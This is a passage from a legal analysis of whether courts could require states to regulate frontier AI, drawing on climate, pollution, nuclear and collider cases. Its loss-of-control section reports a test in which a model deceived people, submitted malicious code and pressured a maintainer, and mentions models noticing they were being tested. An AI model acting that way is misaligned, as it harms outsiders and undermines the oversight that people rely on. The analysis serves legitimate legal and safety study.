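On 30 January 2025 the court decided whether its new association rule applied to another widespread danger. *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* concerned the *Terra dei Fuochi*, or land of fires, an area near Naples where criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste for decades. Almost three million people live in its 90 municipalities. Five local environmental associations complained to the court, together with residents who had cancer and relatives of people who had died.

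The judges rejected the associations' complaints by six votes to one (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). They did not let the associations act for their members, mainly because the members could complain in their own names, as some had done, and because the case was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change". Landmark Chambers' *The Cannavacciuolo v Italy case* also quotes the court's view that the right to life belongs to an association's members and not to the association. This view is a problem for the example claim, which relies mainly on the right to life. *KlimaSeniorinnen* does not settle the matter, because the judges there decided the association's complaint under Article 8 alone.

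Two judges criticised the distinction between climate change and pollution. Georgios Serghides would have applied the climate rule because the pollution was also widespread, complex and likely to affect later generations (Sefkow-Werner, 2025, *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*). Frédéric Krenc thought the two dangers were similarly uncertain in their reach, and wanted clear guidelines instead of case-by-case exceptions. But he agreed with the result, because the court had made it much easier for the Italian residents to qualify as victims than for the Swiss women. The residents had to show only that they had lived for a long time in a municipality the government listed as polluted, not that the waste had caused their illnesses.

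An AI association could draw its best argument from Krenc's reasoning. If the court demands that individuals show exceptional exposure to AI, almost nobody will be able to sue, and the main practical reason for turning away the Italian associations will no longer apply. If it applies the easier test, it will have to decide who lives in the danger zone, and if the danger is a loss of control over AI, everyone does. The judges might well prefer to open the court to one serious association rather than to the whole population. They could also decide that nobody may sue, as in the nuclear test case.

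The ruling leaves a small opening for such an argument. The judges wrote that they could see no other "special considerations" in the Italian case, so they did not limit these to climate change in principle. They did not explain what else might count. *Developing boundaries of human rights in environmental claims*, by barristers at Francis Taylor Building, describes the majority's approach as narrow. Sommardal suspects that the court is also worried about its workload.

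The narrow reading seems to have support beyond the judges who disliked *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Raffaele Sabato, who had voted with the majority for the Swiss association, sat with Eicke in the seven-judge chamber that decided the Italian case. Serghides appears to have cast the only vote for the Italian associations, which would mean that Sabato voted against extending the rule to them. The Grand Chamber of seventeen, which decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, could still take a different view.

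The court used the definition of a "real and imminent" risk to life from its climate judgment, *KlimaSeniorinnen*, to decide whether the waste created such a risk, though it did not use that judgment's rule about who may sue. The definition requires a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is close enough to the people concerned in place and time. The judges found that Italy had violated the right to life by failing to respond properly.

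The court can also deal with a diffuse danger without using the climate rules. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (July 2025), three former MPs complained that Britain had done too little about Russian interference in its elections. The court considered their complaint even though the danger extended beyond them and beyond Britain, and it found no violation. The former MPs relied on the right to free elections. A voter or candidate can connect a complaint under that right to their own position more easily than a complaint based on a general fear of AI.

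### Relying on the older cases instead

The association could leave the climate rules aside and argue that training frontier models is a dangerous activity, like running a chemical factory. It would then avoid asking a judge to extend a controversial ruling, which British judges in particular might welcome. The older cases on dangerous activities require rules suited to the activity and its level of risk, and they do not depend on a treaty target or an emissions budget.

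The Italian case makes this route more attractive. The European Court of Human Rights held that uncertainty about how the pollution had affected a particular person did not remove the state's duty to protect people from a known general risk. The judgment lists among its legal materials the Inter-American Court's conclusions on precaution, from its 2017 opinion and its later ruling on the La Oroya metalworks. An AI association could use the same materials without mentioning the climate.

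But the Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s and had information about rising cancer rates, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe is not known in this way. The association would also give up two advantages of the climate rules. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges left states less freedom than usual over whether to commit to tackling the danger and what goals to set, while in the older cases the margin of appreciation is generally wide. Under the older cases, associations also cannot sue on behalf of people whose lives are at risk, except in rare situations like Câmpeanu's.

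The loss of standing matters more in some countries than in others. A Dutch association could still sue at home, as Urgenda did before *KlimaSeniorinnen*, and would need the climate rule only if it lost there and went to Strasbourg. A British association would probably need individual claimants from the start. The people most exposed to misuse of AI would be of little help as claimants in a case about loss of control.

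### Which reading is more convincing

The narrow reading is more convincing on standing. The judges expressly tied the association rule to climate change, then refused to extend it to a danger that resembled climate change more closely than AI does. Sefkow-Werner criticises that refusal but concludes that it confirms how singular *KlimaSeniorinnen* is. The broad reading is more convincing on the duty to protect people, because the judges built that duty from older cases and have since used part of their climate reasoning outside climate cases. The association should therefore base the state's duty on the older cases and use *KlimaSeniorinnen* mainly to argue that somebody must be able to enforce it.

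A Dutch case might get an answer from Strasbourg sooner than usual. Protocol 16 to the Convention lets the highest courts of states that have joined it ask the Strasbourg court for a non-binding opinion on a question of principle in a case before them. Eicke mentioned this procedure as one way to raise the climate issues he thought the court had decided too early. The Netherlands, unlike the UK, has joined the protocol, so the Dutch Supreme Court could ask whether the Convention requires protection from a danger like frontier AI without the association first having to qualify as an applicant in Strasbourg.

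## Proving that the danger is serious enough

A court that lets the association sue still has to decide whether frontier AI is dangerous enough that the state has a duty to protect people from it. Unlike the governments in the climate cases, the British or Dutch government would dispute most of the association's claims about the danger. The closest precedent is therefore a German case in which a woman argued that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth.

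### The collider case

In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich asked the German courts to protect her from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, the European nuclear physics laboratory near Geneva. Under one theory of gravity, its collisions might create miniature black holes. She feared that these would keep growing by pulling in the matter around them, and that in the worst case they could destroy the planet in less than five years. Germany was one of CERN's 20 member states, and she wanted its government to press CERN to limit the collider's energy to a level that older machines had already reached, at least until somebody had disproved the danger by experiment.

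Most physicists thought they had several separate arguments disproving the danger from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). It was uncertain whether the collider would make any black holes, and theory predicted that any it made would evaporate at once. Even if the theory was wrong, cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, at higher energies, without doing any harm, as the LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Bewertung der Sicherheit von Teilchenkollisionen am LHC* points out. And if small black holes could destroy planets or stars, very dense stars such as white dwarfs could not exist.

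After the administrative courts refused to help her, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) declined on 18 February 2010 to hear her complaint about the collider (2 BvR 2502/08). It found the complaint inadmissible because she had not shown that her right to life might be at risk. The court did not object that she had sought only urgent relief and skipped a full trial. The collider would have reached the energies she feared before a trial could end, and if she was right, a later victory would have been worthless. An association seeking urgent relief against a new AI model could make the same argument, though it should not expect much from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. When other critics of the collider complained there in August 2008, the court took three days to refuse to suspend the experiments, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and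 Slides Forward*.

### The German rule on improbable disasters

The German judges based their reasoning on the state's protective duty. How probable a danger must be before the state has to act depends on how bad it could be:

| Possible harm | When the state has to act |
|---|---|
| Harm to life or health in general | The worse the harm could be, the lower the probability that is enough |
| Serious harm to a large number of people | As soon as there is a recognisable tendency towards it |
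| An apocalyptic event caused by a scientific project | Unless current science and technology practically rule it out |
| Harm that depends on a purely hypothetical chain of events | Never, because this is residual risk, which everyone in a technological society has to bear |

The court used reasonable doubt to separate residual risk from other risks. Where the harm could be catastrophic or apocalyptic, the state must take suitable precautions if there is an understandable explanation of how it might happen and either scientists discuss the possibility or experts at least cannot completely exclude it. If the state itself takes part in the risky activity, it must stop taking part.

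The court asked whether a risk was more than speculation before it considered how bad the harm would be. This let it avoid multiplying probability by deaths, which would treat a yearly one-in-100-million chance of human extinction the same as the certain loss of about 80 lives a year.

Read literally, the rule favors an AI claimant, since many scientists discuss human extinction from AI and few would call it impossible. But it comes from a three-judge chamber that could have dismissed the complaint without adopting so broad a rule. The rule also leaves the government to decide which precautions are suitable.

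### Why she lost

The woman was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court. The judges found several faults in her case:

- She relied on isolated warnings, which do not oblige the state to investigate further, let alone to refute them.
- She did not properly engage with the physicists' refutations. Some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished, and nobody had worked them out even in outline.
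- Her causal account was circular and nobody could test it independently. She argued in effect that the experiments were dangerous because of the disasters she thought they might cause.
- She relied on the size of the disaster to make up for these gaps, but even the destruction of the Earth does not excuse a claimant from showing how it could happen.

The court feared that a looser standard would let anyone stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning. It noted that even the few scientists on her side claimed only that nobody had yet refuted their models, while most physicists who had studied the question considered the scenarios refuted.

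The judges also said that a court cannot settle a scientific controversy in the government's place. The government must consider all tenable scientific views, use the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk. If it has done this responsibly, it may rely on established science. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages examined the black hole fears in 2008, and the lower courts found that the German government had identified and assessed the risk as it should.

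### A reactor that everyone knew was dangerous

Much of the collider rule came from a 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. A farmer who lived less than a mile away sued over its licence. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that produces plutonium, and a higher administrative court doubted whether the general wording of the Atomic Energy Act was enough to permit one.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act, which required operators to take every precaution necessary in the light of current science and technology to get a licence. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and lower still "as the type and consequences of harm become more serious". But the authorities could license a reactor without absolute certainty that it would never cause damage. Nobody knew whether breeder technology would prove useful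 or harmful, so the judges left the decision about whether to pursue it to parliament and the government. They added that all state bodies must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time, and that parliament may have to reconsider its decision if circumstances change.

In the collider order, the court explained that Kalkar did not help the complainant because everyone in Kalkar agreed that radioactivity kills and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it. In the collider case, people disagreed about whether the danger existed at all.

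Misuse of AI looks more like Kalkar. Nobody doubts that an engineered virus or an attack on a hospital's computers can kill, so the dispute is about how much a frontier model adds to the danger and how well its safeguards work. Loss of control is closer to the collider, because some experts doubt that the danger exists. The comparison with Kalkar is also too favourable to the British government, because the German judges accepted residual risk under a statute that required the best available precautions, and the UK has no such statute for frontier AI.

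### What Strasbourg means by a real and immediate risk

The example claim would depend more on the Strasbourg cases. These cases deal with risk regulation, although Seminara (2017) observes in *Risk Regulation and the European Convention on Human Rights* that studies of the subject often leave out human rights law.

The basic test comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and killed his father. The court held that the police violate the right to life if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from a criminal, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost because the police could not have known at any decisive stage that the risk was so serious.

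The rule for dangerous activities suits the association better. In 1993 methane exploded in a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried the shacks below, killing 39 people. Experts had warned of such an explosion two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court found that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities had known that people living near the tip were in danger. It did not matter that the authorities could not have said who would die.

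In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), neighbours of the Mühleberg nuclear plant wanted a court to review the government's decision to extend its licence. The European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to eight that they had no right to such a review, because they had not shown a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent". Judge Pettiti, dissenting with six colleagues, asked why people should have to prove that a danger is imminent before a court will examine it. He also cited the neighbours' point that the authorities had already given them iodine tablets in case of an accident.

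The neighbours of a second plant, Beznau II, lost despite having expert evidence. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), they submitted a German research institute's report that found serious safety defects and said that other central European countries would no longer tolerate the risks. The court ruled against them because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger to themselves, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Swissinfo reports that the judges regarded the use of nuclear power as a policy decision.

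A government defending an AI case would quote both rulings, and the association would have two replies. First, the rulings concerned access to a court under Article 6, not how much risk the right to life allows. Second, Switzerland regulated its reactors with licences, inspectors and yearly safety reports, and a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency had visited Beznau. By contrast, the association is complaining that frontier AI has no such system.

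### When uncertainty did not excuse the state

In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the case about the gold mine that used cyanide, a father and son could not prove that pollution from the mine's broken dam had worsened the son's asthma. They still won, because official studies showing a serious risk to people's health were enough to oblige Romania to protect them.

The court went further in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste near Naples. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, thinks the ruling stands out for its focus on the right to life. A few years earlier, the court had used the weaker right to private life in a case about a steel plant, although studies showed that more people were dying near it (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

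The European Court of Human Rights did not require the applicants to prove that the waste had caused their illnesses. Studies from 2004 and 2005 had not established that link, but the Court held that they had raised "credible prima facie concerns" that called for urgent research. In 2011 the US Navy had issued precautionary measures for its own staff in the area. Investigating a risk is one of the most important parts of the duty to protect life, so a state that fails to investigate cannot use the resulting ignorance to deny that it had a duty. The Court held that Italy should first have found out where the contamination was and how bad it was, and then acted on the results.

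This is the association's best Strasbourg authority on evidence. The British government would struggle to argue that the risk from frontier AI is too uncertain if the risk is uncertain mainly because the government has never required developers to let anyone examine their models.

But Italy did not dispute that dumping toxic waste is dangerous, and its authorities had long known about the problem. Verfassungsblog explains that if a pollutant makes a population sicker, a court can assume it has raised the risk for each person exposed. There are no comparable population data for an AI catastrophe.

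Showing that the danger is "imminent" is another difficulty. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch judges took "immediate" to mean directly threatening, but under the Strasbourg definition the threat must also be close in time. The Italian applicants met that condition because they had lived with the pollution for years. An association suing over AI could make the same argument about cyberattacks, but for loss of control it would need testimony from experts who expect the danger soon.

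### The UN Human Rights Committee

General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2018 guidance on the right to life, requires a threat to be reasonably foreseeable. This standard is easier for the association to meet than "imminent", because people can foresee a danger that is decades away.

More specifically, the Committee says that states must keep private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, which would support a duty to deal with AI models that help people make biological weapons. It also opposes developing autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to respect the right to life. It does not discuss AI systems that escape their developers' control.

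However, the Committee may apply its foreseeability test strictly. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Torres Strait islanders lost their right-to-life claim partly because they had not shown a real and reasonably foreseeable risk of physical danger or extreme hardship to themselves. Three members objected that this test came from deportation cases and was too strict for a state's duty to protect people in its own territory. A claimant in an AI case could cite them, but the majority's view carries more weight.

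### How many experts are worried

An AI claimant would easily pass the first part of the collider test, because the warnings are far from isolated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts debated the question for months with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events.

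| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment? | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will people's inability to control advanced AI cause this? | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% |

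The researchers gave a higher figure for the narrower question, which makes no sense if their answers were careful estimates. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. Both surveys are also several years old, and AI has changed greatly since then. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that governments should not base policy on such numbers. They said forecasters are guessing, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate and no accepted theory from which to derive one.

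They are largely right about the numbers, but under the collider rule a claimant only needs to show that scientists seriously discuss the possibility, not how likely it is. Even the superforecasters' median estimate is about one in 260, a risk that is hard to describe as practically ruled out.

CERN insisted that its collider was safe, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some critics think such statements advertise how powerful the products are. A judge should probably give more weight to decisions that burden the companies. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

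### Misuse: a chain of events that others can check

The collider complainant also failed because nobody could test her account independently. The association would not have this problem with cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and that the model had carried out most of the operation.

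On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute thought this supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest rating for cyber risk.

The government would point out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. These are fair objections to treating the test as a forecast. But the institute's finding is unusually valuable to a court because it comes from the government's own testers, so the state could hardly claim that it did not know.

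The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. According to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (February 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. No one is known to have killed anybody with a biological weapon developed with a model's help, and someone with good instructions would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. But scientists can test how much a model helps, so this danger also fits the German idea of a recognisable tendency towards serious harm.

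### Loss of control: a chain with missing links

People could lose control of AI only if AI systems worked for long periods without supervision, pursued aims that their developers did not intend, evaded the people overseeing them, and gained enough power that nobody could stop them.

Researchers have some evidence for all of these steps except the last. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, it did not attack less often. No harm resulted. The incident shows that a model can deceive people and act in ways that could harm outsiders while pursuing a task, but not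 that it could keep control of anything once people noticed.

The International AI Safety Report concluded in February that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways. The government would quote that conclusion, and the association would reply that much stronger models have appeared since.

One common argument about loss of control could run into the same problem as the black hole complaint. Misbehaviour in a test counts as evidence of danger, but when a model behaves well, some people say that it may have recognised the test and be hiding its intentions. A judge could reasonably object that no result would count against the theory. The association should raise this possibility only where it has evidence. It has some, because the institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but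 more often said they were being tested.

The association's account is also harder to check against settled knowledge. Physicists used well-tested theory to refute the collider complainant's fear. No comparable theory predicts what a more capable AI system will do, so nobody can refute or confirm the fear of losing control as thoroughly.

### Answering the sceptics

The German court expected the complainant to engage with the arguments against her. An association suing over AI would have to do the same, and the best arguments against its case do not assume that AI is weak.

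In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations change more slowly, and that this will affect how soon AI changes the world more than the technology itself will. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers anyone can check and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

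They argue that a capable model is not necessarily a powerful one. A model that proves theorems or breaks into a test network does not thereby run a power grid, and people can decide how much authority to give it. The association could answer that attackers can use AI whether or not organisations have adopted it, and that a model can harm outsiders whose permission nobody sought, as in the institute's test. This answer works well for cyberattacks but less well for extinction.

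Kapoor and his co-authors also consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against AI risks. That view would give the government a respectable alternative to regulating developers. It could spend money on hospital backups and disease monitoring, and tell the judge that it had chosen a different means of protecting life.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, has a different objection. It argues that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts from the harm that existing systems already do, and from the companies responsible. This argument is about priorities and does not show that a catastrophe is unlikely. It could still matter in Strasbourg, where the judges consider a state's limited resources and competing priorities. A government could say that it had put discrimination in welfare and policing first, but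 it would have to show that it was acting against that discrimination and lacked the resources to address catastrophic AI risk as well.

### Whether anyone can rule the harm out

Under the collider rule, current science must practically rule out an apocalyptic result. The most relevant evidence is an October 2026 review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was true.

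The government would rely only on METR's agreement, but METR agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

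For a judge, METR's position is very different from the physicists' in 2010. The physicists had several independent reasons to think the collider safe, and at least one of them, the survival of dense stars, did not depend on what the machine did. METR's main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models improve. The association can therefore use the review as good evidence that the state needs to keep checking, though it offers little support for a claim that a catastrophe is likely now.

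### What a judge can do when experts disagree

A judge may defer to the government. In the collider case, the German court held that weighing competing scientific views is the executive's job. English judges take a similar approach. In *Mott* (2016), a dispute over salmon fishing in the Severn, the Court of Appeal held that courts should give an official body extra leeway when it makes scientific predictions.

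A judge can defer to an assessment of the danger only if somebody has made one. If the British government had asked its AI Security Institute whether voluntary testing was enough, and had published a reasoned answer, a judge would very likely accept it. If the government has no such answer, the judge can order it to produce one without deciding which experts are right.

Johnson (2009), a legal study of the collider that MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) found startling, proposed a bolder approach in which judges who cannot follow the science examine how the people vouching for safety reached their conclusion. Judges can ask whether the theory behind that conclusion keeps changing, whether the work was careful, and whether the assessors have a stake in the result or belong to a group that discourages doubt.

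Judges routinely ask such questions about witnesses. For frontier AI, the answers would favour outside testing, because developers profit from the models they assess. METR had doubts about Anthropic's methods even though it agreed with the conclusion. But the same questions apply to the people giving the warnings. Some work for organisations that raise money to prevent an AI catastrophe, and a government's lawyer would ask them about that.

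A judge could also look for narrower points of agreement. Experts whose estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of ten or more may still agree that frontier models help attackers and that nobody can yet reliably verify what a model will do. Those two findings might be enough to establish a duty to investigate, as in the Italian case, without the court deciding whether humanity is in danger.

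The association would therefore do better to put misuse first and use loss of control as a further reason for the same rules. The evidence on misuse supports requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and perhaps official permission before a model's release. It gives less support to the demand for permission before training, because outsiders can hardly misuse a model that does not exist yet. The association would have to rest that demand mostly on loss of control, where its evidence is weakest.

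## Tying the danger to the state that is sued

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and neither country is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Besides showing that frontier AI is dangerous, the association therefore has to show that the British or Dutch government owes protection to the people at risk, and that this government's rules could make them safer. The Strasbourg court ruled on both of these points for climate change on 9 April 2024, in two different cases.

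### Only the home state

Six young people from Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights about heatwaves and wildfires, which they blamed on the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries, as Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) recounts. The court rejected the whole complaint in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024).

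Article 1 of the Convention limits a state's duties to people within its jurisdiction. The young Portuguese applicants did not live in the other 32 countries they sued, and they did not fit either of the main exceptions, which cover a state's control of a foreign area or of a person. They therefore proposed a new test, under which a state would have jurisdiction over anyone whose Convention interests it controls.

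The judges accepted much of the argument behind this test. They agreed that states have ultimate control over the emissions from their territory, that those emissions harm people abroad who have no vote there, and that climate change threatens humanity's existence. But they held that jurisdiction requires control over the person, not just the person's interests. Otherwise almost anyone in the world could claim against any European state, and the Convention would become "a global climate-change treaty". Nor did the other states' ability to help give them jurisdiction. In an earlier case, the court had held that being able to bring French women and children home from Syrian camps did not in itself give France jurisdiction over their ill-treatment there. Verfassungsblog describes the outcome as predictable in light of such cases.

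The complaint against Portugal failed instead because the young people had gone straight to Strasbourg, although Portuguese law would have let them sue at home to protect the environment without showing a personal interest.

Someone in Amsterdam could therefore complain about the Netherlands, but not about the UK's failure to control Google DeepMind. They might reasonably argue that AI differs from greenhouse gases, but that probably would not be enough. The judges stressed that greenhouse gases come from everyday activities and not from particular installations, and they expressly left aside more localised cross-border harm, while a frontier model comes from a known company and a small number of data centres. But the judges worried most about the unlimited number of possible claimants, and a dangerous AI model could also harm people anywhere. The judges also declined to adopt the Inter-American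 Court's broader rule on cross-border harm.

### Danger from abroad

A state may still have to protect its own residents from a danger that starts in another country. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss women complained partly about emissions from producing Switzerland's imports, an estimated 70 per cent of the country's carbon footprint in 2015. The Swiss government replied that it had no jurisdiction over factories abroad. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this objection because the women lived in Switzerland and so were within Swiss jurisdiction. It treated the extent of Switzerland's responsibility for those emissions as a separate question.

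By the same reasoning, if criminals use an AI model developed in California to attack a hospital in Leeds, the patients are within the UK's jurisdiction, but they would still have to show what the UK should have done.

*Ilaşcu v. Moldova and Russia* (2004) concerned four men held by Russian-backed separatists in Transdniestria, a part of Moldova that its government did not control. The Strasbourg court held that Moldova still had to take the diplomatic, economic, judicial and other measures in its power to protect the men's rights. A Dutch government therefore could not end the case by pointing out that it does not control California. However, Moldova was dealing with known prisoners on its own territory, and the court required only that it make an effort.

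### A real prospect of making a difference

Lawyers often test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's failure. Few climate claimants could pass that test, because the harm comes from the whole world's emissions. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Strasbourg judges accepted that this makes the link between one state's failure and the harm "more tenuous and indirect" than with local pollution. They held that a state can be responsible if it failed to take reasonable steps that offered a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

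The test is older than the climate cases. *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), a precedent the judges cited, concerned a teacher who sexually abused a nine-year-old pupil in 1973. The Irish state paid for primary schools but left the Catholic Church to run most of them, and had no effective system for detecting and reporting abuse. The former pupil won without having to prove that such a system would have prevented the abuse. This case could help an association suing over AI, because Ireland was at fault for leaving a risky activity to private managers without proper supervision.

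The test makes it easier to prove what better rules would have achieved, but the claimant must still prove the danger. The judges required evidence of a risk above a certain threshold and some causal connection between that risk and the state's failure.

Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, objects that the court announced the test and then did not apply it. The judges found the breach in four and a half pages, without asking whether filling the gaps in Swiss climate law would have had a real prospect of reducing anyone's harm, or whether the necessary measures would have placed a disproportionate burden on Switzerland, which they had said also matters.

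Stoyanova thinks this was more than carelessness. In her account, a court uses causation to work out what a state has to do. The court names a measure, asks whether it would have helped to prevent a particular harm, and can then say whether the state should have taken it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* no individual qualified as a victim, so the court had no particular harm to start from, and the state's duties stayed abstract. She adds that the court had applied the test inconsistently in earlier cases, which did not involve many states contributing to one harm.

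Stoyanova's criticism is convincing, although the missing step mattered less for climate change than it would for AI. Nobody in the Swiss case doubted that emitting less CO2 limits warming, so the court could concentrate on whether Switzerland had a proper plan. With frontier AI, people disagree about whether a given rule would reduce the danger at all. An association could hope that a judge would find a breach from the lack of rules alone, as the Strasbourg court more or less did, but a British judge who had read Stoyanova would also ask whether rules would reduce the danger.

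The association should therefore supply the missing step for each of its demands. For example, outside testers might discover that a model can break into hospital networks. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and fewer criminals could use it. This is a plausible account of a real prospect of reducing the harm. Requiring permission before release would make it more plausible, because the authority could refuse until the safeguards worked. Requiring permission before training is again the hardest demand to support.

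### How much one country's rules can achieve

Switzerland also argued that its emissions were too small to matter, which the judges called the "drop in the ocean" argument. They replied, much as the Dutch judges had in *Urgenda*, that each state has its own share of responsibility and cannot evade it by pointing to other states. A state's obligations depend on its own capabilities, not on what other states do.

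Part of this answer comes from the UN climate convention, which has no counterpart for AI. But the judges also relied on general rules about several states causing one harm. In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), for example, the court held Greece responsible for an Afghan asylum seeker's living conditions there, and Belgium for sending him back. Under these rules, the British government could not excuse itself simply because the American government had also failed to regulate AI.

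The rule on shared responsibility does not establish that British rules would achieve anything. Any country that emits less CO2 helps a little, but the danger from AI may come from a single developer. A country's rules could then matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where that developer is.

Suppose that five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is about 4.9 per cent. If one company is in the UK and British rules halve its risk, the total falls to about 4.4 per cent. The UK has then removed about a tenth of the world's risk, which surely counts as a real prospect of altering the outcome. Now suppose that one of the foreign companies is reckless and has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is then about 52 per cent, and British rules would lower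 it by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is a small share of the danger, but a government would not normally ignore a one-in-400 chance of saving its population.

The calculation assumes that the other companies carry on as before, which the British government would dispute. If strict rules slowed DeepMind down, a less careful competitor might take its place, or DeepMind's parent company might move the work abroad, and the total risk could rise. This is a better argument than the drop in the ocean, because it gives a reason to think the measure could do harm, not just little good. The association would need evidence against it, such as the leading developers' existing promises to assess their models. A company would probably have little reason to leave the country to avoid assessments it says it already does.

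For the Netherlands, which has no leading developer, the same calculation gives a benefit of zero unless Dutch rules change what foreign companies do.

### What a country without developers can do

Such a country has several ways to influence foreign developers:

| Means | What the state could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Forbid companies to offer untested models to its residents | Companies can still train the models abroad, and people can download open ones |
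| Data centres | Make operators identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power | Developers can rent it elsewhere |
| Chip equipment | Refuse export licences for the machines that make advanced chips | It does nothing about chips that already exist |
| Diplomacy | Press for common rules and inspections | Other governments may refuse |

At least one country without a leading AI developer has used access to its market to get an American company to make small changes to its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month, and restored it after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. But these changes were easy to make, and a company asked to delay its best model for months might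 prefer to do without Italian customers for a while.

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. American AI developers depend on chips made with these machines, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling them to China. In theory, this gives the Netherlands more power over frontier AI than the UK has. A judge is very unlikely to order the government to use that power, because cutting off chip factories in Taiwan or the United States would damage the Dutch economy and its alliances, and the Convention does not require states to bear a disproportionate burden. The association could still mention ASML if the government claimed it had no power over frontier AI.

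The example claim asks only for rules about developers. In the Dutch variant, it would be strongest as a demand for a rule that companies must let outsiders test a model before offering it in the Netherlands. Even this rule would help mainly against misuse by people who use the official product, because a model that escaped its developer's control in California could cause harm in the Netherlands without being offered on the Dutch market.

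### German duties to people abroad

The German Federal Constitutional Court has gone further than the Strasbourg court on what a state owes to people in other countries. Its judgment of 15 July 2025 concerned the American air base at Ramstein. The US air force told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it was building a satellite relay station there, partly to steer armed drones in other countries, and Germany did not object (Frau and Brunner 2026, *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*). The men who brought the case had lost relatives in an American drone strike in Yemen in August 2012, and they wanted Germany to stop the United States from using the base for such strikes.

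They lost in Cologne, but in 2019 a higher administrative court ordered the German government to make sure that strikes involving Ramstein complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned this order in 2020. The Constitutional Court then rejected the men's complaint, but held that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even in matters that involve other countries. The mandate becomes a specific duty to protect life when:

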